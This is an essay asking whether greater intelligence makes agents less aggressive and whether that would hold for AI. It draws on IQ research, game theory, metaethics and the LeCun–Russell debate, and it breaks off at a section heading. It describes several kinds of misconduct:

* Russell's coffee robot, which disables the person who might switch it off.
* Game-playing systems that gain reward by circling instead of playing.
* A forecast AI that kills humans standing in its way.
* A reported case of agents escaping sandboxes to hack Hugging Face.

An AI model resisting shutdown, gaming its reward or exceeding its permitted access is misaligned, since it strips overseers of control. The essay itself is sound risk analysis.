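# Does greater intelligence make agents less aggressive, and would this hold for AI?

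## What the question means

People who score higher on intelligence tests are, on average, violent less often. Some writers infer that artificial intelligence will likewise become more peaceful as it becomes more capable. Others think the human pattern is little or no guide to machines. The disagreement affects how dangerous we should expect advanced AI to be. If the inference is sound, each gain in capability makes AI somewhat safer, but if it fails, a more capable system may simply be better at whatever it does, including causing harm.

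One argument for the hopeful view rests on test scores, and another on the history of education. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the second in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), arguing that education has made people better at reaching their goals and has also improved the goals themselves. Both arguments use what intelligence or learning does in people to predict what it would do in a machine.

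### Three steps from people to machines

The inference needs three claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

The correlation between higher intelligence and less violence has to be real, and the way researchers measure violence can distort it. They often use arrests and convictions, so if more intelligent offenders are caught less often, a prison sample will exaggerate the correlation.

Intelligence also has to cause the difference. A childhood head injury could lower a person's test scores and shorten their temper, and the two would then go together although neither caused the other. Causes can also be weaker or stronger. The psychobiologist Ángel Romero-Martínez, interviewed by the journalist Eric Dolan in *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (2026), calls low IQ a "facilitator" of violence rather than a direct cause. On this account, having fewer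 mental resources for handling stress and settling disputes makes a person more likely to lash out when provoked, but doesn't make them violent without provocation.

Finally, for the finding to transfer to AI, the same cause has to be at work there, and whether it is depends on the cause. If clever people fight less because they tend to hold good jobs, which they could lose if convicted, that cause would be missing in an AI, which has no salary to lose. If they fight less because they foresee the consequences better, an AI could well have the same foresight, but how it acted would depend on which consequences it wanted. An AI might also outperform everyone in whom the correlation has been measured, and a trend that holds between an IQ of 80 and an IQ of 130 may change or stop outside that range.

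### Intelligence, IQ and capability

Intelligence is the ability to learn, to reason and to find effective means to ends. Definitions vary a good deal, but *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a similar and widely used one, in which intelligence measures how well an agent can achieve goals across a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal or a program.

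The formula does not specify the agent's goals. If intelligence were defined to include wisdom or kindness, more intelligent agents would be less aggressive by definition, but it would be unclear whether the systems companies are building are intelligent in that sense. The narrower definition does not settle whether getting better at reasoning tends to change what an agent wants.

Psychologists usually measure intelligence in people with IQ tests, which score each person relative to other people, with the average set at 100. Researchers usually measure AI by its performance on tasks, such as the share of programming problems a system solves, and the usual term for what they measure is capability. The two measures have no common scale, so nobody can convert a model's improvement on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) into IQ points.

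People have given AI systems IQ tests, but Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* against reading the results as human scores. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Their objection is based on measurement invariance, the statistical requirement that people with the same amount of a trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a test doesn't measure the same trait in both groups. Test designers check their questions against samples of people. If answers are linked to the underlying ability differently in a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it), a score of 130 may not mean the same thing for the model as for a person, who could probably also do many things the test didn't ask about.

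AI also has a different profile of abilities from humans. *Large Language Model Psychometrics (2025)*, a review of psychological testing of large language models, describes their intelligence as "jagged" because they do well in fields such as mathematics and coding but fail at some tasks that people find trivial. So even a solid finding about IQ and violence in humans would not show which of an AI's abilities should make it less aggressive.

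*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals through perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system that works by computation. A maximal capacity is what someone can do at their best, which may be far from what they usually do. Aggression is something an agent actually does, so a person who is able to talk their way out of a quarrel may still prefer to fight.

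### Three ways of doing harm

Aggression is behaviour meant to harm or coerce another agent. Psychologists often mention only harm. For example, *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment*, a study of laboratory tasks for measuring aggression in men, defines it as behaviour intended to harm another person who wants to avoid that harm. Coercion belongs in the definition because a successful threat is aggressive even though it may injure nobody, as when a robber's victim hands over the wallet.

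Reactive aggression is an impulsive response to frustration or a threat, while proactive aggression is planned and used to achieve a goal. *The Short-Term Influence of Sibling Proactive and Reactive Aggression* takes its examples from the playground. A child who hits back after being teased is reactively aggressive. A child who uses force, perhaps without anger, to dominate other children is proactively aggressive.

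*Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior* distinguishes aggression from accidents, and from a surgeon's cut, by the intent to harm. Harm without hostility is damage that an agent does as a side effect of pursuing a goal, with no wish to hurt anyone. For example, a farmer ploughing a field destroys the nests of mice, perhaps knowingly, but has nothing against the mice. Much of the worry about AI concerns this kind of harm. In the stock example, which Aaronson discusses in order to dispute it, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips takes the iron it needs from human bodies.

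An agent could lose its reactive aggression and still be capable of proactive aggression and of harm without hostility. Reactive aggression requires a provocation, an angry or fearful response, and too little self-control to restrain it, so the outbursts stop if the agent becomes calmer or gains self-control. Proactive aggression requires only a goal and the judgement that hurting or threatening someone is a good way to reach it. The patience and foresight that prevent outbursts also make the agent better at planning this kind of aggression. Harm without hostility requires even less: a goal, the power to pursue it, and too little concern for anyone in the way.

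Biologists make a similar distinction, between reactive and proactive aggression. The primatologist Richard Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, links the docility of humans and domesticated animals to a low propensity for reactive aggression, and treats the relation between docility and proactive aggression as unknown. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), Wrangham said that the two kinds involve the same parts of the brain but different connections between those parts, so natural selection can increase one while reducing the other.

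The two kinds of aggression often mix in real people. Someone who broods on an insult for a week and then takes carefully planned revenge fits neither description well, and *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that researchers dispute any strict sorting of offenders into two classes. The distinction works better for motives than for people. It is also useful for AI, because a system that never loses its temper has shown only that it lacks reactive aggression. If the system never had a temper, its calm isn't even much evidence of self-control.

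How often an agent does harm also differs from how much harm it does in total. If a more capable system attacked half as often but did ten times the damage each time, it would be less aggressive but do five times as much damage overall.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Researchers cannot ethically provoke real violence in a laboratory, so many of them study something milder, the willingness to gain at another's expense. Their favourite tool is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, which means to cheat, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the payoffs in dollars. With players called Ann and Ben, they are:

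| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | Ann 3, Ben 3 | Ann 0, Ben 5 |
| **Ann defects** | Ann 5, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 1 |

Suppose they play once and never meet again. If Ben cooperates, Ann gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, Ann gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Whatever Ben does, Ann earns more by defecting. Ben is in the same position, so if each tries to maximize their own payoff, both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating. The same dilemma arises with any sums for which defecting against a cooperator pays the most, mutual cooperation the second most, mutual defection the third most, and cooperating with a defector the least, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains.

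Ann needs to know only her own payoffs to conclude that she should defect. She doesn't have to predict Ben's choice or know what he stands to gain. Greater intelligence therefore gives her no reason to cooperate in a single round, and may just help her reach that conclusion sooner.

Ann would cooperate if she cared enough about Ben's payoff. Suppose she values a dollar for Ben as much as a dollar for herself. If Ben cooperates, cooperating is now worth 6 to her (3 and 3) and defecting 5. If Ben defects, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. She should therefore cooperate whatever Ben does. With these payoffs, it is enough that she values Ben's dollar at more than two-thirds of her own. Repeated play can also give her a reason to cooperate, since a player who cheats in one round may be punished in later ones. So an intelligent player might cooperate out of concern for the other player or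 to do better in later rounds, and only the first reason would still apply in a game that really was the last.

Defection is not quite aggression, because Ann may want the 5 dollars without caring that Ben gets nothing. She is then more like the farmer than the bully. We can learn much more from the game about whether players show restraint when they could gain by cheating than about their temper.

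### How to read the numbers

Studies of intelligence and violence mostly report two kinds of figure. One is the correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and describes how closely two things vary together. A correlation of zero means that knowing one does not help predict the other, and a negative correlation means that as one rises, the other tends to fall. In an invented example, if the correlation between intelligence and aggression were −0.2 and both traits followed the usual bell curve, about 56 per cent of people in the more intelligent half of the population would be less aggressive than the median person, compared with 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated. That would be a real tendency with many exceptions, and the correlation would not show what causes it.

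A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around the average, and on most IQ tests it is 15 points. A standardised difference of 0.5 between violent and non-violent people would therefore mean that violent people scored 7.5 points lower on average. The groups would still overlap heavily, with about 31 per cent of non-violent people scoring below the violent group's average. Most low scorers would also be non-violent. If 2 in 100 people overall were violent, about 4 in 100 people with an IQ under 85 would be.

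### Four views

Four main views compete over what a more capable AI would do.

The most hopeful version of the claim is that greater intelligence leads agents to understand more and so to care about better things. If this is true, more capable AI will do less harm of every kind, including harm that would benefit it and that nobody would discover.

Another argument for optimism is that aggression comes from evolved drives, which machines lack. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), where they treat intelligence as a means to goals, not a source of them. If they are right, AI will have no urge to dominate however capable it becomes, and the danger will come from how people use it.

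The pessimistic view is that intelligence can serve any goal and makes power useful. An agent with no drive to dominate may still seek control over others because control helps it get whatever else it wants. If this view is right, a more capable AI whose goals conflict with ours will do more planned harm and more harm without hostility, even if it is calm.

The remaining view is that peace depends on incentives and the balance of power, and that agents behave well when they would lose more than they gain by behaving badly. If this is right, a capable AI will cooperate as long as people can detect its cheating and respond to it, but may behave differently once they cannot.

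All four views allow for an AI that is polite, patient and slow to anger, so observing such an AI does little to show which view is right. The views differ on what an AI would do if it could get something it wants by harming someone and could expect to get away with it.

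## The view that greater intelligence gives agents better aims

The most hopeful of the four views is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not harm us because it would have better aims. J. Storrs Hall gave an early version of this view in *Beyond AI*, arguing that people became morally better by becoming smarter, and that machines smarter than us and free of our animal heritage should become better than us.

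### What education does to people's goals

Aaronson uses the argument from education against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and science but now care mostly about heroin. But Aaronson argues that it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and aims that far. Since "orthogonal" means at right angles, Aaronson proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead, in which intelligence and aims are largely but not completely independent.

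The metaphor has an exact counterpart in statistics, where a correlation is the cosine of an angle. An angle of 90 degrees corresponds to a correlation of zero, 80 degrees to about 0.17, and 60 degrees to 0.5. Aaronson gives no figure, but a pretty large angle presumably means a real tendency with many exceptions.

The evidence for this view is historical. Aaronson says that education widened people's sympathies and helped to end slavery and emancipate women. The psychologist Steven Pinker has told this kind of history at book length. Aaronson also argues that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice must think that education is good only for people who already share their values, and must prefer everyone else to stay ignorant, a conclusion he cannot accept.

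Someone can accept the thesis and still think that education improves people. The improvement may come from pupils' existing capacity for sympathy and their teachers' choice of material, rather than from better reasoning. German schools after 1933 taught racial doctrine, and presumably made many pupils' aims worse. If such teaching doesn't count as education because it makes people's aims worse, then the claim that education improves people is true only by definition.

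Aaronson also concedes that the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and sold the technology abroad, had never learned how to build nuclear weapons. Education can improve the average person's goals while making the few people with bad goals far more dangerous. This seems to me the more serious problem for AI, because even one superintelligent system with bad goals could do unacceptable harm.

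The economist Scott Sumner made a similar claim in a 2025 conversation with Nate Soares, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to be disastrous. According to Bayesian Investor's *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), a blog post written in reply, Sumner thinks agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that this trend will continue beyond the human level. He also defended this optimism in a podcast debate, Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). According to Bayesian Investor's *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025), Sumner followed the philosopher Richard Rorty in that debate by treating moral truth as dependent on a society and its history, rather than relying on timeless moral truths.

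Sumner even thinks that an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. He argues that if Nazis built an AI, an unaligned version would have more sympathy for Jews than one faithful to Nazi values. That is plausible, but the example favours his view because Nazi aims were so bad that almost any departure would improve on them. If an AI's makers had decent aims, an unaligned version could have much worse ones.

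*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* divides Sumner's optimistic view into two predictions. It considers the first, that the agents who dominate the future will cooperate with each other, over 90 per cent likely. It finds the trends less reassuring for the second, that these agents will include humans in their cooperation. We judge the widening of our moral circle (the set of beings whose interests we take into account) by our present standards, so it would look like progress even if we had only been following fashions. The post suggests looking at how people treat chickens. Most people seem to know the ethical objections to factory farming, but their behaviour depends mainly on what the alternatives cost. If AI ever has the kind of power over us that we have over chickens, it may understand our interests and still do little to protect them.

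### The Second World War as a test

Aaronson calls the Second World War a "gargantuan, civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the more intelligent and thoughtful people, who broke the Axis codes and built the atomic bomb. The professors who supported Hitler, he says, were mostly second-rate and resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions.

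Quite a few other gifted scientists and mathematicians supported the Nazis. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize in physics before they campaigned against what they called Jewish physics. The mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, after whom colleagues later named a branch of geometry, led a student boycott of the lectures of Edmund Landau, a Jewish professor at Göttingen. Wernher von Braun, an SS officer, directed the design of the V-2 rocket, which concentration camp prisoners assembled in conditions that killed thousands of them.

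The regime's leaders were intelligent too. Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the Nuremberg prison, gave the 21 defendants in the main trial a German version of a standard IQ test and published the scores in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). They averaged 128, which only about 3 per cent of people reach. Hjalmar Schacht, the former head of the central bank, whom the court acquitted, scored highest, at 143. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported more than 100,000 Jews from there, scored 141, and Hermann Göring 138. Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, had the lowest score, 106.

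These scores show that high intelligence does not guarantee decent aims, but Aaronson never claimed that it does. They are weaker evidence about whether more intelligent people tend to have better aims. Rising to the top of any large state takes ability, so the ministers of a humane government would probably have scored well above average too. To find out whether intelligence made Germans less likely to support Hitler, researchers would have to compare the scores of supporters and opponents with similar education and backgrounds.

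The outcome of the war is even weaker evidence. Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Lise Meitner left Germany because the Nazis persecuted people of Jewish descent, and an equally cruel regime that persecuted some other group might have kept them. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which inflicted most of the German army's losses. Even if we accept Aaronson's account, it would show that decent societies attract intelligent people, but the hopeful view of AI requires intelligence to make agents decent.

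### From moral truth to moral conduct

Aaronson admits to being "just enough of a moral realist" to think that an AI which pursued wisdom would not kill us for our iron. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants. Philosophers have built a more general argument on it, which needs no evidence from history:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants.
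2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Any agent that knows what it morally ought to do is motivated to do it.

It follows that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2021) calls a combination of claims like these the "Moral Realism Tall Order", since philosophers dispute every one of them and the argument needs them all. His version includes the slightly stronger claim that the agent actually does what morality requires. Moral motivation alone may not be enough for that, because other motives can outweigh it.

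The first premise is respectable. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted moral realism or leaned towards it. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree on them. The paper does not call this certain, because it is an open question how humans or machines discover such truths. The second premise is less secure than the comparison with mathematics suggests, because mathematicians can check a proof but there is no agreed way to check a moral claim, and a set of moral beliefs could be consistent and still false.

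But the argument depends most on the third premise, because without it an AI could know every moral truth and ignore them all. This premise is usually called motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it as the view that there is a necessary link between sincerely judging an act wrong and having at least some motivation not to do it. Externalists deny that the link is necessary and think someone can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong yet feel no reluctance to steal.

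In the survey that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of the specialists favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 per cent would accept both realism and internalism (0.65 × 0.41). The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Many internalists hold a weaker version of the view, on which moral judgements motivate only agents who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

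A thought experiment in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives some support to the idea that reason can correct what we want. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on the day and that he will be the one who feels it, so he has made no factual mistake, yet his preference seems irrational. Perhaps a wish to turn the world into paperclips is irrational in the same way, and a fully rational agent would drop it.

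The man may be irrational, but he could still have an IQ of 150 and organise his life brilliantly around his odd preference. If being rational includes wanting sensible things, as Parfit thought, then someone can be very intelligent without being fully rational. AI systems are becoming more intelligent, but whether they will also become rational in this sense is disputed.

Dung's further reply works even if strong internalism is true. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give good ethical advice, but have no inclination to act on any of it. An externalist would say that the professor knows what is right and doesn't care. A strong internalist has to say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements, and is perhaps using the word "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. They disagree about how to describe the professor, but both can accept that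 such a person could exist. The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone. Strong internalism implies only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung does not find reassuring.

I think this reply succeeds. An internalist could insist that a superintelligence would make genuine moral judgements, but by the internalist's definition, this means it would be motivated by them. The internalist would then be assuming the motivation that the argument was supposed to establish.

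Even if all three premises are true, we might not like the result. Häggström discusses a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the true morality requires us to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed it might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. *Against Coercion* makes the related point that an AI which followed objective moral values would do so whether or not its designers wanted it to. So even a perfectly moral AI would be safe for us only if morality favoured our survival.

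### Could a dangerous mind question its own goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. They mean instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to achieve a given goal, when they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But when they say that a superintelligence would escape our control, they mean general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, and humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing.

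A chess program can beat every human player and is a danger to nobody, because it computes only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of things outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win if someone switches it off. People look beyond the game all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could consider killing its opponents couldn't also consider whether winning matters that much. It seems arbitrary to assume that it could do one but not the other.

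Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider the thought that something matters more than winning, but need not accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods. If "matters" means "helps me win", then it is false that anything matters more than winning, and a very intelligent machine would see that. If "matters" refers to some independent moral standard, the machine might agree that something matters more but still try to win, because it cares only about winning. Dung likewise distinguishes the ability to reconsider a goal from a motive to change it, and an agent that judges by its present goal will usually find reason to keep that goal.

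This argument works well for an agent with a single fixed goal, but AI systems may not be like that. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better aim. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. He later conceded that this answer was a bit circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the critics dispute. Aaronson, one of those critics, argues that ChatGPT's goal could be to be friendly and helpful, or to predict the next piece of text, or both, or neither, and that future systems may also have partial or malleable goals. A system like that might well change its aims by thinking about them.

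The changes need not be improvements, though. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky discuss this in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that some people grow kinder as they learn and reflect, but regard this as a contingent fact about humans. People have wants about their own wants. For example, someone with a bad temper may wish to be more patient, and reflection helps that person become so. An AI's wants about its wants would come from its training, and Soares and Yudkowsky expect them to be as strange as the rest of its preferences. If so, reflection would change the AI in strange ways. In the simplest case, an AI whose only goal was to make tiny titanium cubes would get better at making them as it got smarter. It would not take up friendship or justice instead, because that would produce fewer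 cubes.

The general point seems right to me, and it doesn't depend on AI having a single goal. I'm less sure that an AI's higher-order wants would be strange. A system that learns from human writing is trained on many descriptions of people trying to become better, and it might pick up some of that ambition.

Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a useful picture in which an AI's goal moves as the AI reflects, until it comes to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal can come to rest almost anywhere. If the full realist argument is true, it can come to rest only at the correct morality. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, with the starting point determining which one the goal reaches. Reflection could then improve an AI's aims, but only if its designers had given it a starting goal in the right region.

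### Learning morality along with everything else

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest argument, which Dung sets out and answers. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as a sign of this. If so, it would be hard to remove an AI's moral responsiveness without damaging its general problem-solving. Railton claims only that moral abilities might normally come with general problem-solving abilities, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

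Dung objects that an ability is not a goal. An AI could judge better than anyone what people ought to do and still want only to make paperclips. This is a good objection if Railton means skill at moral reasoning. But "responding" to someone's pain could include being moved by it. In that case, Railton is making a claim about how minds develop, which only evidence can settle.

Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Designers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at earning it. Some game-playing systems have discovered that they can collect points forever by moving in circles, and they use their skill for that pointless end instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire the full range of human abilities no matter which reward it was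 trained on, and notes that the argument may not extend to other ways of training AI.

Psychopaths are a test case for this view, and both sides cite them as support. According to Bayesian Investor, Sumner expects psychopaths to be incapable of empathy because something is missing from their cognition, which would fit Railton's suggestion. Bayesian Investor disagrees, quoting an AI search engine's summary of expert opinion, which says that psychopaths can empathise but typically choose not to unless it serves their goals. The summary is weak evidence, but if it is correct, even some humans can understand other people's feelings without caring about them. Most people do both, but this may be because humans inherit a disposition to care about one another, which an AI would have to acquire in some other way.

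## The view that aggression comes from evolved drives, which machines lack

LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Zador, a neuroscientist, also expect AI to be peaceful, but for almost the opposite reason. They think intelligence gives an agent no aims at all, good or bad. In Scientific American, they compared intelligence to horns and sharp claws, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight.

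The desire to dominate comes from natural selection. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them win social rank and so have more offspring. LeCun and Zador think people expect any very intelligent thing to want to rule because intelligence and the drive to dominate went together in our history. An AI did not have to survive and breed to exist, so it did not need a survival instinct or the urge to dominate, which they trace to that instinct.

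### Elephants, orangutans and people in power

LeCun and Zador suggest that we might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over access to them. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

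The fighting among male elephants supports this argument. Males and females presumably differ little in intelligence but a lot in how much they fight, so something other than intelligence must explain that difference. The females show that an animal can be very intelligent without seeking dominance, but we can't infer from them how common such minds would be among machines.

LeCun and Zador add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. This is weaker evidence, because few people of any kind are among the smartest. If the smartest are the top 1 in 1,000, and power-seekers are ten times as likely as other people to be in that group, about 99 per cent of power-seekers would still be outside it, even though intelligence and power-seeking were correlated.

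Pinker made a similar case in *Enlightenment Now*, from which Popular Science adapted *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He thinks that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation. Human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection is competitive, but a designed system could have different goals. His example is the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

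### Why this view does not say that intelligence pacifies

This view does not support the claim that intelligence makes agents peaceful. LeCun, Zador and Pinker all accept something close to the orthogonality thesis. On their view, an AI would be peaceful at any level of intelligence because it would not want to dominate anyone. If someone did build an AI with a drive to dominate, more intelligence would make it more dangerous. The finding that more intelligent people are less violent is also not relevant, since those people have evolved tempers to control and an AI would not.

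An AI without a drive to dominate should not fight over status, but it could still plan harm in pursuit of some other goal. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, begins with a scenario of this kind, from a 2025 forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote. An AI covers the land with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans an impediment, and kills them with biological weapons. Although Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous", the AI in the forecast kills people because they are in its way, not because it has an alpha-male psychology.

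In 2018, Pinker also argued that such stories require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. He counts the ability to interpret what people mean and balance conflicting goals as part of intelligence. This is a good reply to the fear that an AI will misunderstand us, but it is less convincing about an AI that understands us and doesn't care. Pinker's own separation of intelligence from goals allows for such an AI.

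Much of the 2026 debate between Pinker and Alexander is about how capable AI will become, rather than what drives it will have. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes Pinker's argument that intelligence isn't a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an omniscient machine. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that later models will at some point exceed humans. He adds that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures at simple sums, which they soon did. Alexander's record on predicting AI capabilities is clearly better. But even if he is right about them, it doesn't follow that AI will want power.

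### The robot that fetches coffee

When LeCun posted the 2019 article on Facebook, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, objected in the comments. He described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that nothing else has any value to it, and that the person has a 1 per cent chance of switching it off. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses it. Any chance above zero gives the same result. The robot presses the button because it cannot deliver coffee if it is switched off. It has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power. This is a simple case of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give an agent reasons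 to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 5 per cent chance that other people would destroy the robot first, the robot could expect only 0.95 and would do better to leave the person alone. But this deterrent weakens as machines become harder to destroy. Zador also pointed out that an all-powerful robot needn't kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things we should try to avoid.

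LeCun's main reply was that designers would build in safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, but nobody is stupid enough to leave out the brakes. In the coffee example, a penalty of 2 for harming a person would make pressing the button worth −1, so the robot would not press it. LeCun also said that designers could add new terms to the objective of a machine that misbehaved, much as laws and education correct people. If that failed, he said, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

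The penalty works only for harms the designer thought of. The same robot could protect its off switch without penalty by locking the person out of the room. Richard Mallah, who works on AI safety, objected that there are too many such caveats to list, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before they get it right.

Russell's real-life example was Facebook, whose software had once chosen what to show people by maximising clicks. LeCun said that the company had dropped this objective years earlier, and he saw this as an ordinary case of finding a mistake and fixing it. For Russell, it proved that clever people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. They were both right, but the example is reassuring only if future mistakes can also be fixed. Facebook's software did nothing to stop engineers from changing its objective, but the coffee robot would have a reason to stop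 them, since with a new objective it might fetch less coffee.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones. He again cited orangutans, which would presumably benefit from power but don't seek to dominate. However, an orangutan has many hardwired drives, including fear and hunger, that compete with any plan to gain power, while Russell's robot has only one drive.

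Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the dispute came down to whether people can give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not. He also worried that, even if good safeguards existed, some greedy or foolish person might release an AI without them. The two concerns are worse in combination, because if 1,000 developers each had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of getting the safeguards right, the chance that at least one would fail is about 63 per cent.

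### From missing drives to built-in ones

LeCun has since argued less from the drives that AI lacks and more from the drives that engineers would give it. Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes his tweet that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". He compared them to political and business leaders' staff, who are often smarter than their bosses.

Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun, proposed in August 2025 giving AI "maternal instincts" to counter its goal to "get more control". According to The Decoder, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal, "objective-driven AI", in which a machine can act only to achieve specific goals and within strict guardrails. The guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple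 rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun says they would be the AI equivalent of animals' instincts and drives.

This is harder to achieve than the 2019 article suggested. If AI lacks a drive to dominate, nobody has to do anything to keep it that way, whereas a drive to submit has to be built correctly into every system. Nobody knows how to write a rule for empathy, though one about kitchen knives may be easy. Current language models also acquire their behaviour mostly through training, not from objectives that engineers write by hand. The human writing they learn from could give them our habits of domination as well as our better ambitions.

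LeCun remains confident that AI has no urge to dominate. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do", and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. This explanation fits his view, but it fits Russell's argument equally well, because on his account the agents broke into another company's systems without any urge to dominate.

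In Seoul that October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean reporter Park Ji-eun (2026) in *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. His claim about today's AI gets weaker as AI improves, whereas the argument about horns was supposed to hold however intelligent machines became.

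### Could selection give AI the missing drives?

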